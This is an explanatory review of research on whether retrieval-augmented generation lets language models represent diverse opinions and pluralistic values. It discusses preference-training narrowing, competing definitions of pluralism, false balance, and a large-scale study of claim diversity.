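# Whether retrieval-augmented generation helps language models represent pluralistic values and diverse opinions

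## How retrieval changes an answer, and three meanings of pluralism

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents related to a question, and a language model uses them to write its answer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Without the search step, it answers from its training alone, which is called unaided generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG under that name to address factual weaknesses in language models. A model's training stops at some date, its knowledge is patchy, and it cannot easily show where a statement came from.

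Many questions that people put to such systems, such as whether the United States should cut immigration, have no purely factual answer. In June, the polling firm Gallup (2026) asked American adults whether immigration should "be kept at its present level, increased or decreased". Of those asked, 35% chose the present level, 31% an increase and 29% a decrease, and 5% gave no opinion. More evidence about wages or public budgets would change some people's minds, but many disagree about what a country owes to outsiders and to its own citizens, and evidence does not settle that. A question is contested in this sense when informed people disagree about it because of values, interests or interpretation, and not only because facts are missing. Any answer of readable length omits some views. The hope is that retrieving documents by many authors will help answers include a wider range of them.

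### From question to answer

When a model is given the immigration question without any documents, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The arguments that appear, and their order, depend on the wording of the question and on numerical values set during training.

Before anyone asks a question, the builder of a retrieval system chooses the collection of documents it can search, such as a newspaper's archive, Wikipedia or the web. This choice lets in new views and excludes others, since no later search can find an argument that no document in the collection makes. Software then splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented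 Generation in the Agentic Era*, that fixed cuts like these can break a text in the middle of a thought. This is a particular problem for opinion writing. If a columnist spends two paragraphs stating the case for lower immigration in order to rebut it, a passage taken from those paragraphs can read as support.

A separate model turns the question and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the texts, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The retriever then ranks the passages by how close they are to the question. This ranking does not account for whether the top passages differ in stance, that is, whether they support, oppose or stay neutral towards a cut.

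Only the top few passages go on to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a concrete set-up: five passages, pasted into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 with an instruction to answer from that context. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this selection the "primary decision-making component" of the system, and for contested questions the description fits. The original design by Lewis and colleagues makes the effect of the cut-off easy to see, because it computes the probability of an answer as a sum over the top-ranked passages:

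P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

P(passage | question) is higher for passages that match the question more closely. The sum leaves out any passage below the cut-off, even one that just misses it, so that passage's argument doesn't affect the answer, however different it is from the rest. Most current systems put the retrieved passages into one prompt instead of summing, but they also leave out passages below the cut-off.

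Builders often add steps around this core. Some systems rewrite the question before searching. In one technique, HyDE, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and the retriever looks up documents that resemble it. If the draft reflects the model's usual position on immigration, the search will tend to return documents that share that position. Tang and colleagues observe that such choices are made before the system has retrieved any evidence, and that a bad one yields "a weaker answer with no trace of where it was lost". After the search, other components may reorder the passages, prune them or compress them into summaries. Pruning can easily remove a dissenting view that fills only one sentence of a long passage. In newer "agentic" systems, the language model chooses the searches and decides after each result whether to run another. Such a system can search again for a missing side of the argument,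 but it can also stop after one search that returned only one side.

Finally, the generator can omit a view that appears in the retrieved passages or add one that none of them contains. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of factual questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages held the answer. Those answers came from training, and opinions from training can enter a retrieval-based answer in the same way.

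### Why unaided answers tend to be narrow

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model's first round of training, on huge quantities of text, pushes it to give each answer about as often as the writers of that text gave it. This training therefore does not by itself make the model one-sided, though common views still have the advantage because each reader gets one answer and the likeliest text is usually conventional. The larger loss of diversity seems to come after this first round.

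Developers next collect human judgements on pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the answers that people preferred. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this preference training leads when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to its rival. The ideal end point of training is a model that produces y with probability

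π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability of y before preference training and β sets how strongly the procedure holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With β = 0.1 and no initial leaning, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

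Under this formula, a near tie among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the Gallup poll, 31 people wanted more immigration for every 29 who wanted less. If raters divided that way over two one-sided answers, the trained model would argue for more immigration 66% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01. These figures are not a forecast, because real training may not reach the end point the formula describes, and raters also reward tact and balance.

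Narrowing can occur even where raters have nothing to disagree about. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to raters' preference for familiar text. Their evidence includes 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned model assigned it a higher probability.

Measurements mostly agree with the theory. Sorensen and colleagues gave survey questions to models before and after this later training. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance between the model's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example answers, without preference comparisons, can become either too varied or too uniform, depending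 on the model and the dataset.

Opinion polls supplied much of the early evidence. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. On most topics, the models were about as far from the general public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Tuning on human feedback tended to widen the gap, and one of the newest models put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to many countries with 2,556 questions, including whether employers should favour nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce. On a choice between a good democracy and a strong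 economy, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83% of Russians in the survey chose it. All these models are obsolete, and few people ask an assistant multiple-choice poll questions, but the method of comparing a model's spread of answers with that of real people is still useful.

By 2025 researchers had turned to free-form answers and to how similar models from different companies are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

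Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs that answered one prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real effect probably remains, but nobody can say how large it is without human answers to the same requests. The requests also came from a collection dominated by creative writing, and results from tasks such as writing a metaphor about time may not apply to questions about immigration policy.

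The evidence on values is stronger because it compares models with people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers that expressed different values, then examined what 21 models wrote for the same everyday prompts. They compared the two on dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. In every country, people's preferences were spread along both dimensions. The models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, which holds only 41% of the human preferences. In sets of four answers, the average model included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Another language model classified the answers, with 80% to 91% accuracy on labelled examples, and errors at that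 rate could hardly explain such a large gap.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Whether an answer is narrow depends on what we think it should contain. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three views of what it should contain, and the immigration question shows how much they differ.

Under *Overton pluralism*, one answer sets out the full range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political-science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer about immigration would give the case for reducing it, keeping it at its present level and increasing it, along with supporters' reasons for each, such as pressure on housing or gaps in an ageing workforce. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Someone has to decide which views qualify, and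 a loose standard gives fringe positions the same space as major ones.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. For example, if a user asks how Republican voters see immigration, replying that they want less of it would describe only about half of them. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* puts the share of Republicans who want a decrease at 48%, down from 88% in 2024. Durmus and colleagues documented this kind of oversimplification with a question about sex between unmarried adults. By default, their model called it morally unacceptable with a probability of 0.8%. When the model was instructed to answer as someone from Russia, the probability rose to 73.9%. Among actual Russians the figure was about 31%, so the instruction moved the model in the right direction but much too far.

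*Distributional pluralism* means that, over many answers, a model's views occur in the same proportions as in a given population. If a model that matches Gallup's sample were asked the question 100 times, about 35 replies would favour the present level, 31 an increase and 29 a decrease, with 5 undecided. Any single reader could still get a one-sided reply. Public opinion also changes: in June 2024, Gallup found that 55% of Americans wanted a decrease and 16% an increase, so a model that matched the public then would misrepresent it now. The definition also requires a population, and there is no obvious choice for an assistant with users in every country.

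These aims can conflict. If a model gives an Overton answer 100 times, all 100 answers include the case for a cut, which doesn't reflect the share of people who support one in a poll. Saying that retrieval makes answers "more pluralistic" is therefore vague without specifying the kind of pluralism.

### Why retrieval might help, and why it might not

Without retrieval, an answer comes only from the model, which preference training has pushed towards a house style. Retrieval can add passages by many authors whose opinions that training has not altered. Generators also follow the retrieved passages, at least on facts. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each year. It got about 70% right when the copy matched the year in question, and 12% or 4% in the two mismatched cases. If generators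 follow retrieved opinions as they follow retrieved facts, a builder could bring a neglected group's views into the answers by adding its writings to the collection, without retraining the model. Retrieval could also support steerable pluralism by fetching a group's own statements, and distributional pluralism by fetching this year's poll.

The 2020 experiments showed a hint of greater variety, but only in phrasing. In answers to web-search questions, 83.5% of the three-word sequences from one version of the system were distinct, compared with 70.7% for a model without retrieval. Answers can differ in phrasing, and in the facts they state, while all taking the same stance on an issue such as immigration. They can also cover every stance but describe each one in terms that the people who hold it would reject.

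The first reason to doubt retrieval is that the generator sees only a few passages. Suppose 29% of the relevant passages argue for a cut, and five passages are drawn at random. In 18% of draws, none of the five argues for a cut. A view that appears in one passage out of twenty is missing from 77% of draws. Retrievers don't draw at random, so they can do better than this if the builder aims for variety, and worse if the best-matching passages repeat one another. A single model then condenses the five passages into a few paragraphs, and that model has usually had the same preference training that narrows answers written without retrieval. Retrieval could even make assistants more alike if different models all work from the same top-ranked pages.

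Prompting alone can also diversify a model's answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", without giving it any documents. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The models could evidently express these values but left them out by default. A test that compares retrieval only with the bare question may therefore credit the documents with a gain that a one-sentence instruction would have produced.

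## Deciding which views an answer should represent

A system's builder has to decide which views belong in an answer, whether the variety comes from documents or from an instruction. For some questions, only one view belongs. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. Some value judgements meet the second condition. Almost everyone thinks slavery was wrong, so an assistant can say so plainly even though no measurement proves it.

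Choosing which views to represent becomes hard when people disagree, which is also when models do worst. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real moral dilemmas with people's. The models matched people when most people agreed, but when people disagreed, the models missed much of the variation in their judgments and relied on a narrower set of values.

### Questions that more evidence does not settle

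Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that developers have built retrieval for questions with one right answer. They contrast asking what the corporate tax rate in the United States is with asking what small business owners think of current tax policy. Uncertainty about the first question is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from ignorance and shrinks with more evidence. Uncertainty about the second is largely *aleatoric*, meaning that it reflects real variation among people, which more evidence doesn't remove.

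They express the difference with a standard formula for predicting an answer y to a question q from a collection D:

P(y | q, D) = ∫ P(y | θ, q) P(θ | D) dθ

Here θ is the unknown state of affairs that the answer depends on. As the collection grows without limit, the two kinds of question behave differently:

factual question: P(θ | D) → δ(θ − θ\*)

opinion question: P(θ | D) → P_pop(θ)

In the first case, all the probability ends up on the single true value θ\*. In the second, it converges to P_pop, the distribution of opinion in the population. A thousand more posts by business owners would show more precisely how their opinions are divided, but the owners would still disagree.

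Retrieval should therefore reduce the uncertainty in an answer when the question is about facts, but preserve it when the question is about opinions. Suppose 30% of a population opposes a policy, 10% is neutral and 60% is in favour. The uncertainty about a randomly chosen person's view, measured as entropy, is 1.30 bits. Five documents that all favour the policy would cut this to zero if the generator followed them, so they would be ideal for a system designed only to remove uncertainty. Ordinary retrievers rank documents by similarity and do not calculate entropy, so this is an idealised picture of what fact-based tests reward.

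The argument fits questions about what people think better than it fits contested questions. The correct answer to "What do owners think of the tax policy?" is a distribution of opinions, and a good survey could check it. Answering "Is the tax policy fair?" requires a judgment, which the percentage of owners who say yes doesn't determine. A builder who uses P_pop as the target for the second question needs a further reason to let popularity decide how much space a view gets.

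To show the bias towards facts, Agrawal and colleagues audited 36 major evaluation datasets from 2013 to 2025. Only OpinioRAG, which scores summaries of reviews, tests whether a system can synthesise opinions. They rated three others as partial: PIR and BERDS, which test whether retrievers find different perspectives, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. The other 32 are designed on the assumption that questions have right answers. One of them, RAGuard, uses Reddit discussions as examples of naturally occurring misinformation that a system should resist.

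The list includes general exams such as MMLU, which nobody would expect to measure opinion, so the count of 32 somewhat overstates the neglect. The list is also out of date. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used 60 questions and a representative study of 1,208 Americans to measure what share of the participants' clusters of opinion an answer represents. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks the replies in real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. There is still a gap in evaluating retrieval, because a builder can't tell from a finished answer's low score whether the retriever or the generator lost the missing views.

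### Three targets on one scale

Agrawal and colleagues propose that a system for opinions should minimise

L = W₂(P_pop, P_R) + α W₂(P_pop, P_reader) + β max_g Δ_g

W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, based on how much must move and how far. The first term, coverage, compares the population's opinions with those in the retrieved documents, P_R. The second, fidelity, compares the population's opinions with those a reader would infer from the answer, P_reader. The third, fairness, is the largest gap Δ_g between the opinions of any demographic group g and those in the documents retrieved from that group. α and β weight the second and third terms.

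*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the purpose of the fairness term with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages is wrong about both groups but still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly.

Agrawal and colleagues concede that nobody can yet optimise this formula directly. Their system, which labels documents with the opinions found in them, approximates only the first term.

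That term can be calculated by hand for the population above, with opposition at −1, neutrality at 0 and support at +1. This example uses the simpler W₁ distance, which multiplies the share that moves by the number of steps. If the retriever returns five supporting documents, 30% of the weight has to move two steps and 10% has to move one to match the population, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. The table compares this set with three others. Its last column uses a target of one third for each stance instead of the population's shares.

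| Five retrieved documents | Stances covered | Distance from population shares | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for | 1 of 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 for, 1 neutral, 2 against | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 3 for, 1 neutral, 1 against | 3 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 for, 2 against | 2 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

If the aim is to include every reasonable view once, the middle two sets are equally good, because viewpoint coverage measures only whether a stance appears. A builder who wants proportional representation will choose the set with three documents for, one neutral and one against, while one who wants equal space for both sides will choose two for, one neutral and two against. In the last row, a set with no neutral document scores as well on proportions as one that covers every view. Because the distance measure has this weakness, Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for missing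 views.

The distances also depend on where the builder places each view. In the immigration poll, "keep it at its present level" falls between an increase and a decrease, but a person who chooses it may hold that position firmly and object to the label "neutral". An alternative measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't require the builder to place the views. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, use it to assess news recommendation, but note that it treats nearly identical opinions as if they were as far apart as opposed ones.

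They also trace the choice of target to theories of democracy. In participatory theories, citizens need a fair picture of the society they help to run, so prevalent opinions get more space. In deliberative theories, citizens need to weigh opposing arguments, so opinions get equal space. Critical theories favour voices silenced by the powerful, so the proportions are inverted and the rarest opinions get the most space. In the example, literal inversion would give two thirds of the space to the neutral tenth of the population. Critical theorists are unlikely to want this, because they are concerned with marginalised people, and holding an unusual opinion is a poor sign that someone is marginalised.

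Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice to each media company. An assistant can often decide based on the reader's question. A reader who asks what the public thinks needs to know what share of people hold each view, while one who is still forming an opinion needs the best case for each reasonable view and gains little from seeing the popular one repeated. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. That is a reason to retrieve documents by a view's supporters, however few, instead of letting a model paraphrase them.

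The best evidence for giving each side equal space comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They define a neutral answer as the one both sides approve of most equally, chosen from the answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They collected ratings of 1,600 AI answers on 20 divisive issues from 7,434 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and under 0.5 with the other. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer came closest on more than 15%.

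On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for an answer that gave both sides equal space than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. Representing more views can also lower approval, because each added view may annoy someone and makes the answer longer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes a moderate negative correlation in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' work between the share of views an answer represents and its political neutrality.

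### False balance

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if they were equally well supported. Giving each side equal space creates false balance when the question is settled. If the system retrieves two documents for and two against the claim that the climate is warming, half of the answer will argue against the evidence. Giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a fifth of the public denied the warming, denial would get a fifth of the space.

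Asking a model for every reasonable view avoids false balance only if "reasonable" excludes popular errors. Sorensen and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly exclude them, because it accepts any answer that a significant part of the population agrees with. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but say that models at the time did this poorly.

The main risk of false balance may not come from models answering without retrieval. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on settled science with increasingly sceptical prompts, and false balance stayed close to zero. One of them, a Llama model, roughly tripled its statements that scientists agree when the prompts were sceptical. But these results don't show how a model would respond to a prompt full of contrarian documents, which a retrieval rule for finding "both sides" could easily supply.

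Many real questions mix facts and values, so they can't be classified as wholly one or the other. Stray and colleagues separate whether climate change is occurring from whether to tax carbon, and an answer about the tax can treat the first as known while giving several views on the second. Facts and values are not always this easy to separate, because people also disagree about which sources to trust. Still, a builder can split a question into parts and apply a different rule to each. An answer about immigration should give the best available estimate of its effect on wages, with the uncertainty, and present several views on what a country owes to outsiders.

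A system can also make the opposite error of including opinions when a question calls for a fact. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a search for parcel shipping rates in a sellers' forum can return complaints about price rises alongside the official schedule. Ranking by similarity doesn't separate the two, and in this case the answer should use the schedule.

### Small minorities in a short answer

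Proportional representation can round a small minority down to zero when the system retrieves only a few documents. Suppose a share p of the population opposes a policy, everyone else supports it, and the system retrieves five documents. The W₁ distance between the documents and the population is 2p if all five support the policy, and 2 × |0.2 − p| if one opposes it. Including an opposing document reduces the distance only when p is above 10%, so a system that minimises the distance will leave out a minority of 8%. Retrieving twenty documents lowers the threshold to 2.5%, but few readers want an answer built from twenty opinions.

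The fairness term compares demographic groups, so a view held by only 5% of every group can still disappear from all of them. The formula is also undefined for a group from which the system retrieved nothing, which is when the group most needs protection.

Voting theorists have worked on the similar problem of filling a committee so that every sizeable bloc has a representative. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adapts their work to opinions. Its method selects k statements for n people and assigns each statement to an equal share of them. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate that highly. With five statements, the guarantee applies to groups of at least 20% of the population, so in the running example it would cover the 30% who are opposed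 but not the 10% who are neutral.

The method worked well in a trial on abortion policy. A language model turned the free-text opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, and the researchers matched these to a new sample of 100 people. Of the second group, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The theoretical guarantee is weak and the trial covered one issue, but the result shows that five short statements can satisfy most people on a bitterly divisive question. Groups smaller than one fifth are still not guaranteed a statement that represents them.

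Equal space protects small minorities better, but it makes each view's share of the answer depend on how the views are listed. Wu and Bodhwani observe that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, if an answer on immigration gives equal space to three views, the case for reducing immigration gets a third of the answer. If the builder lists the economic and cultural versions of that case separately, it gets half.

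### Who decides what is reasonable

The phrase "reasonable pluralism" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that Rawls considered lasting disagreement among reasonable people a normal feature of a liberal democracy and left "reasonable" vague on purpose. Rawls did explain in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that such disagreement arises because evidence is complex and conflicting, and because people weigh the same considerations differently, partly as a result of their life experience. This suggests asking whether an informed and fair-minded person could arrive at a view, regardless of how many people have.

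Stray and colleagues argue that an answer should include a position when enough people hold it, and that abstract plausibility is not enough. Tests based on popularity and plausibility give different results in important cases. A plausibility test may include a carefully argued case for open borders that too few people support, and exclude a popular conspiracy theory. Plausibility seems the better test for a reader who wants to think a question through, though it gives more power to whoever applies it.

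At present, the developer usually decides which views an answer should represent. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts an answer as biased if it omits perspectives "in domains where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", which leaves the company to judge which viewpoints are legitimate. Sorensen and colleagues describe a more open procedure of surveying a population, grouping the replies into candidate views, then polling people on which of them are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support.

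Once a list of views exists, Wu and Bodhwani suggest scoring an answer on coverage, the share of the listed views that it includes, and validity, the share of its views that are on the list. An answer with three of four listed views and three invented ones scores 0.75 on coverage and 0.5 on validity. If only coverage were scored, a system could improve its score by making up positions.

No procedure for choosing which views to include is completely neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that a moderate view is itself a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Rawls's conclusion that neutrality of effect is impossible. A builder can publish a rule for admitting views and apply it evenly, but cannot promise that each view will influence readers equally.

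Critics of opinion-aware retrieval worry that it will amplify fringe or harmful views. Agrawal and colleagues reply that they want views represented in proportion to their prevalence, so rare views would stay rare. They add that hidden filtering has a drawback too, because users cannot check what a system has excluded. They call for further safeguards where the stakes are high and don't claim to have removed the risk. Stray and colleagues go further and argue that an idea with enough followers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, so suppressing it is likely to backfire. They make an exception for incitement to violence.

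### What a collection contains and what people think

The reply on fringe views depends on knowing how common each view is. Agrawal and colleagues estimate this from the collection, which they acknowledge may be a biased sample. Most collections will be biased, because people post on forums when something annoys them, newspapers employ writers from a narrow part of society, and a few determined people can write hundreds of posts. Adding more of the same material doesn't correct the bias, because the estimate still settles on the opinions of those who write, weighted by how much each person writes.

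The resulting error can be large. Suppose the population is again 30% opposed, 10% neutral and 60% in favour, but opponents post so much more that the forum is 60% opposed, 10% neutral and 30% in favour. A system that reproduces the forum perfectly is at distance zero from its collection and 0.6 from the population. The five one-sided documents in the table were only slightly further from the population, at 0.7. Agrawal and colleagues measure distance to the collection, so their experiments can show that a system represents its documents faithfully, but not that it represents the sellers or hotel guests. The measure used by Vrijenhoek and colleagues has the same limit, because its reference is the pool of available articles.

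A survey gives the builder a target that does not depend on the document collection. However, respondents can choose only among the listed options, and the resulting percentages do not explain why people hold each view. The builder can therefore use the survey to estimate how common each view is and the documents to find the reasons behind it.

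## Comparing answers with and without retrieval

Once a builder has decided which views belong in an answer, the natural test of retrieval is to give one model the same questions with and without documents and compare the answers. The questions have to be the same because assistants that can search the web decide when to do so. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports higher scores on every quality measure for prompts on which the models chose not to search, seemingly because they searched mainly when they could not answer well from training. When the researchers switched search off for the prompts that had triggered it, quality generally fell, though the size and even the direction of the change varied between models and measures.

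An answer's quality is also different from the range of views it covers. In *Search Arena* (2025), users comparing answers from search-equipped systems preferred those with more cited sources, but those sources can all agree. Some researchers have tested cultural values with and without retrieval, but they aimed to match a particular group. Whether retrieval gives varied answers to open-ended questions is "largely unexplored", according to *DIVERGE* (2026).

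### Counting claims in 1.7 million answers

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and four other universities ran the most direct test, first posting their results in October 2025 and later revising them. EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, has accepted the study, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026). The researchers gave 27 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and universal basic income, and the other 125 were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War. Every model answered both with and without retrieval, producing about 1.7 million responses.

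For the retrieval condition, the team downloaded the top 20 Google results for each topic and split the pages into paragraphs. They then added matching paragraphs to each prompt, up to a total of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The Copenhagen team measured claim diversity, meaning how many different statements about the world a set of answers contains, weighted by how evenly they occur. The team calls this "epistemic diversity", a term other researchers define differently. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* uses it for the range of *valid* answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers. In the Copenhagen measure, a false statement adds as much to the score as a true one.

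To score the answers, the team first used a language model to split them into about 70 million short claims. Software then grouped claims that mean the same thing. Two claims match if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. Embeddings alone can't judge this, because the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. For each claim, the team used embeddings only to shortlist the six most similar earlier claims, which a separate model then checked for entailment.

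The next step was to make the samples comparable. Two hundred answers may nearly exhaust what a repetitive model has to offer on a topic while only scratching the surface of a varied one. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in two forests, and the team borrowed their estimate of coverage:

V = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups that contain a single claim, and f₂ is the number that contain two. If a sample of 1,000 claims has 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, V is 0.80, so the next claim from the same model has roughly an 80% chance of belonging to a group already in the sample. For each topic, the team randomly discarded claims until every model's coverage matched that of the model with the lowest coverage.

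The score itself, Hill–Shannon diversity, also comes from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. Suppose a model makes four different claims about universal basic income. If one of them accounts for 70% of everything it writes on the subject and the others for 10% each, D = exp(0.94), or about 2.6. The answers are then as varied as if the model made 2.6 claims equally often. With shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, D = exp(1.33), or about 3.8. A plain count would give both models a four. The score also has a convenient property that entropy lacks: twice as many equally common claims give twice the score, so it makes sense to call one set of answers 70% more diverse than another.

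### How much retrieval added

The team estimated the average effect of each setting with a regression that allows for differences between models. The table shows the sums of these estimates and also includes the text of the Google results, with no language model involved.

| Setting | Estimated claim diversity | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided generation | 940 | |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1,596 | +70% |
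| Text of the top 20 Google results | 2,333 | +148% |
| Text of the top 40 Google results | 3,111 | +231% |

The gain of about 656 from retrieval is large and fairly precise, with a margin of error of 34. The figures for the Google pages are much less precise, with margins of nearly 1,200. They are also probably too low, because the pages contained so many claims that appeared only once that coverage stayed under 20%. Even so, the first three rows suggest that much of the variety in the documents is missing from the answers. The models had paragraphs from the 20 pages as well as what they knew from training, yet their answers closed less than half of the gap between unaided generation and the pages.

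GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with a score of 2,621, but the 40 web pages from Google scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The study describes GPT-5 as 18.6% less diverse than the Google results, but its score is only about 16% lower. The comparison also overstates the diversity people get from search, because few readers finish 40 web pages on one topic, and someone who opens only the first two results will see far fewer claims.

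The October 2025 version of the study could not have included the second set of 20 pages, which the team collected on January 1, 2026. GPT-5 and the best retrieval systems were roughly as diverse as a web search when the comparison used only the first 20 pages. The revised paper's conclusion that every system is less diverse than a web search therefore depends on the added pages. The gain from retrieval does not depend on them, because the retrieval condition used only the first 20.

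Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Relative to a medium-sized model's baseline of 910, small models scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. The team attributes this to large models memorising more text and so settling on the most likely claims about a topic. Errors could also explain the difference, because small models tend to get more facts wrong and every new mistake counts as a new claim. A developer who chose a small model for its diversity would want to check which explanation applied.

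Retrieval also helped more with some countries' topics than others, and the gain correlated with the diversity of the sources (0.73). This limits how much retrieval can help with places that have little published about them in the search language. Without retrieval, the models' claims about particular countries matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. The team left retrieval-based answers out of that comparison and ran its Google searches from the United States, so the study can't show whether retrieval would correct this tilt toward English Wikipedia.

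### More claims and more views

A 70% rise in claim diversity is good evidence that retrieved documents add material the model would otherwise leave out, but much weaker evidence that they add other people's opinions.

Part of the difficulty is that the 656 points are the joint effect of retrieval and deliberate variation. Many of the 200 prompts on a topic matched the same few paragraphs, so the researchers shuffled the ranking of all paragraphs above a similarity of 0.35 to make different prompts draw on different passages. An ordinary retriever doesn't do this, so two hundred people who asked about basic income in slightly different words would tend to get the same top passages, and their answers would probably repeat one another more than the answers in the experiment did.

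The result also depends on the measure. When the team scored the same responses by average similarity between embeddings, the method Jiang and colleagues used in *Artificial Hivemind*, the difference between retrieval and unaided generation disappeared. The team considers embeddings too coarse to pick up the change. The Shannon example supports this view, as does Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that answers to one prompt look alike whatever ideas they contain. But the null result could also mean that retrieval changes the details of an answer and leaves its overall account much the same. Errors in the grouping could also add to the apparent gain. About 14% of the claims that the software left on their own belonged in an existing group. If retrieved text leads models to phrase familiar points in unusual ways, more of those points would be counted as new.

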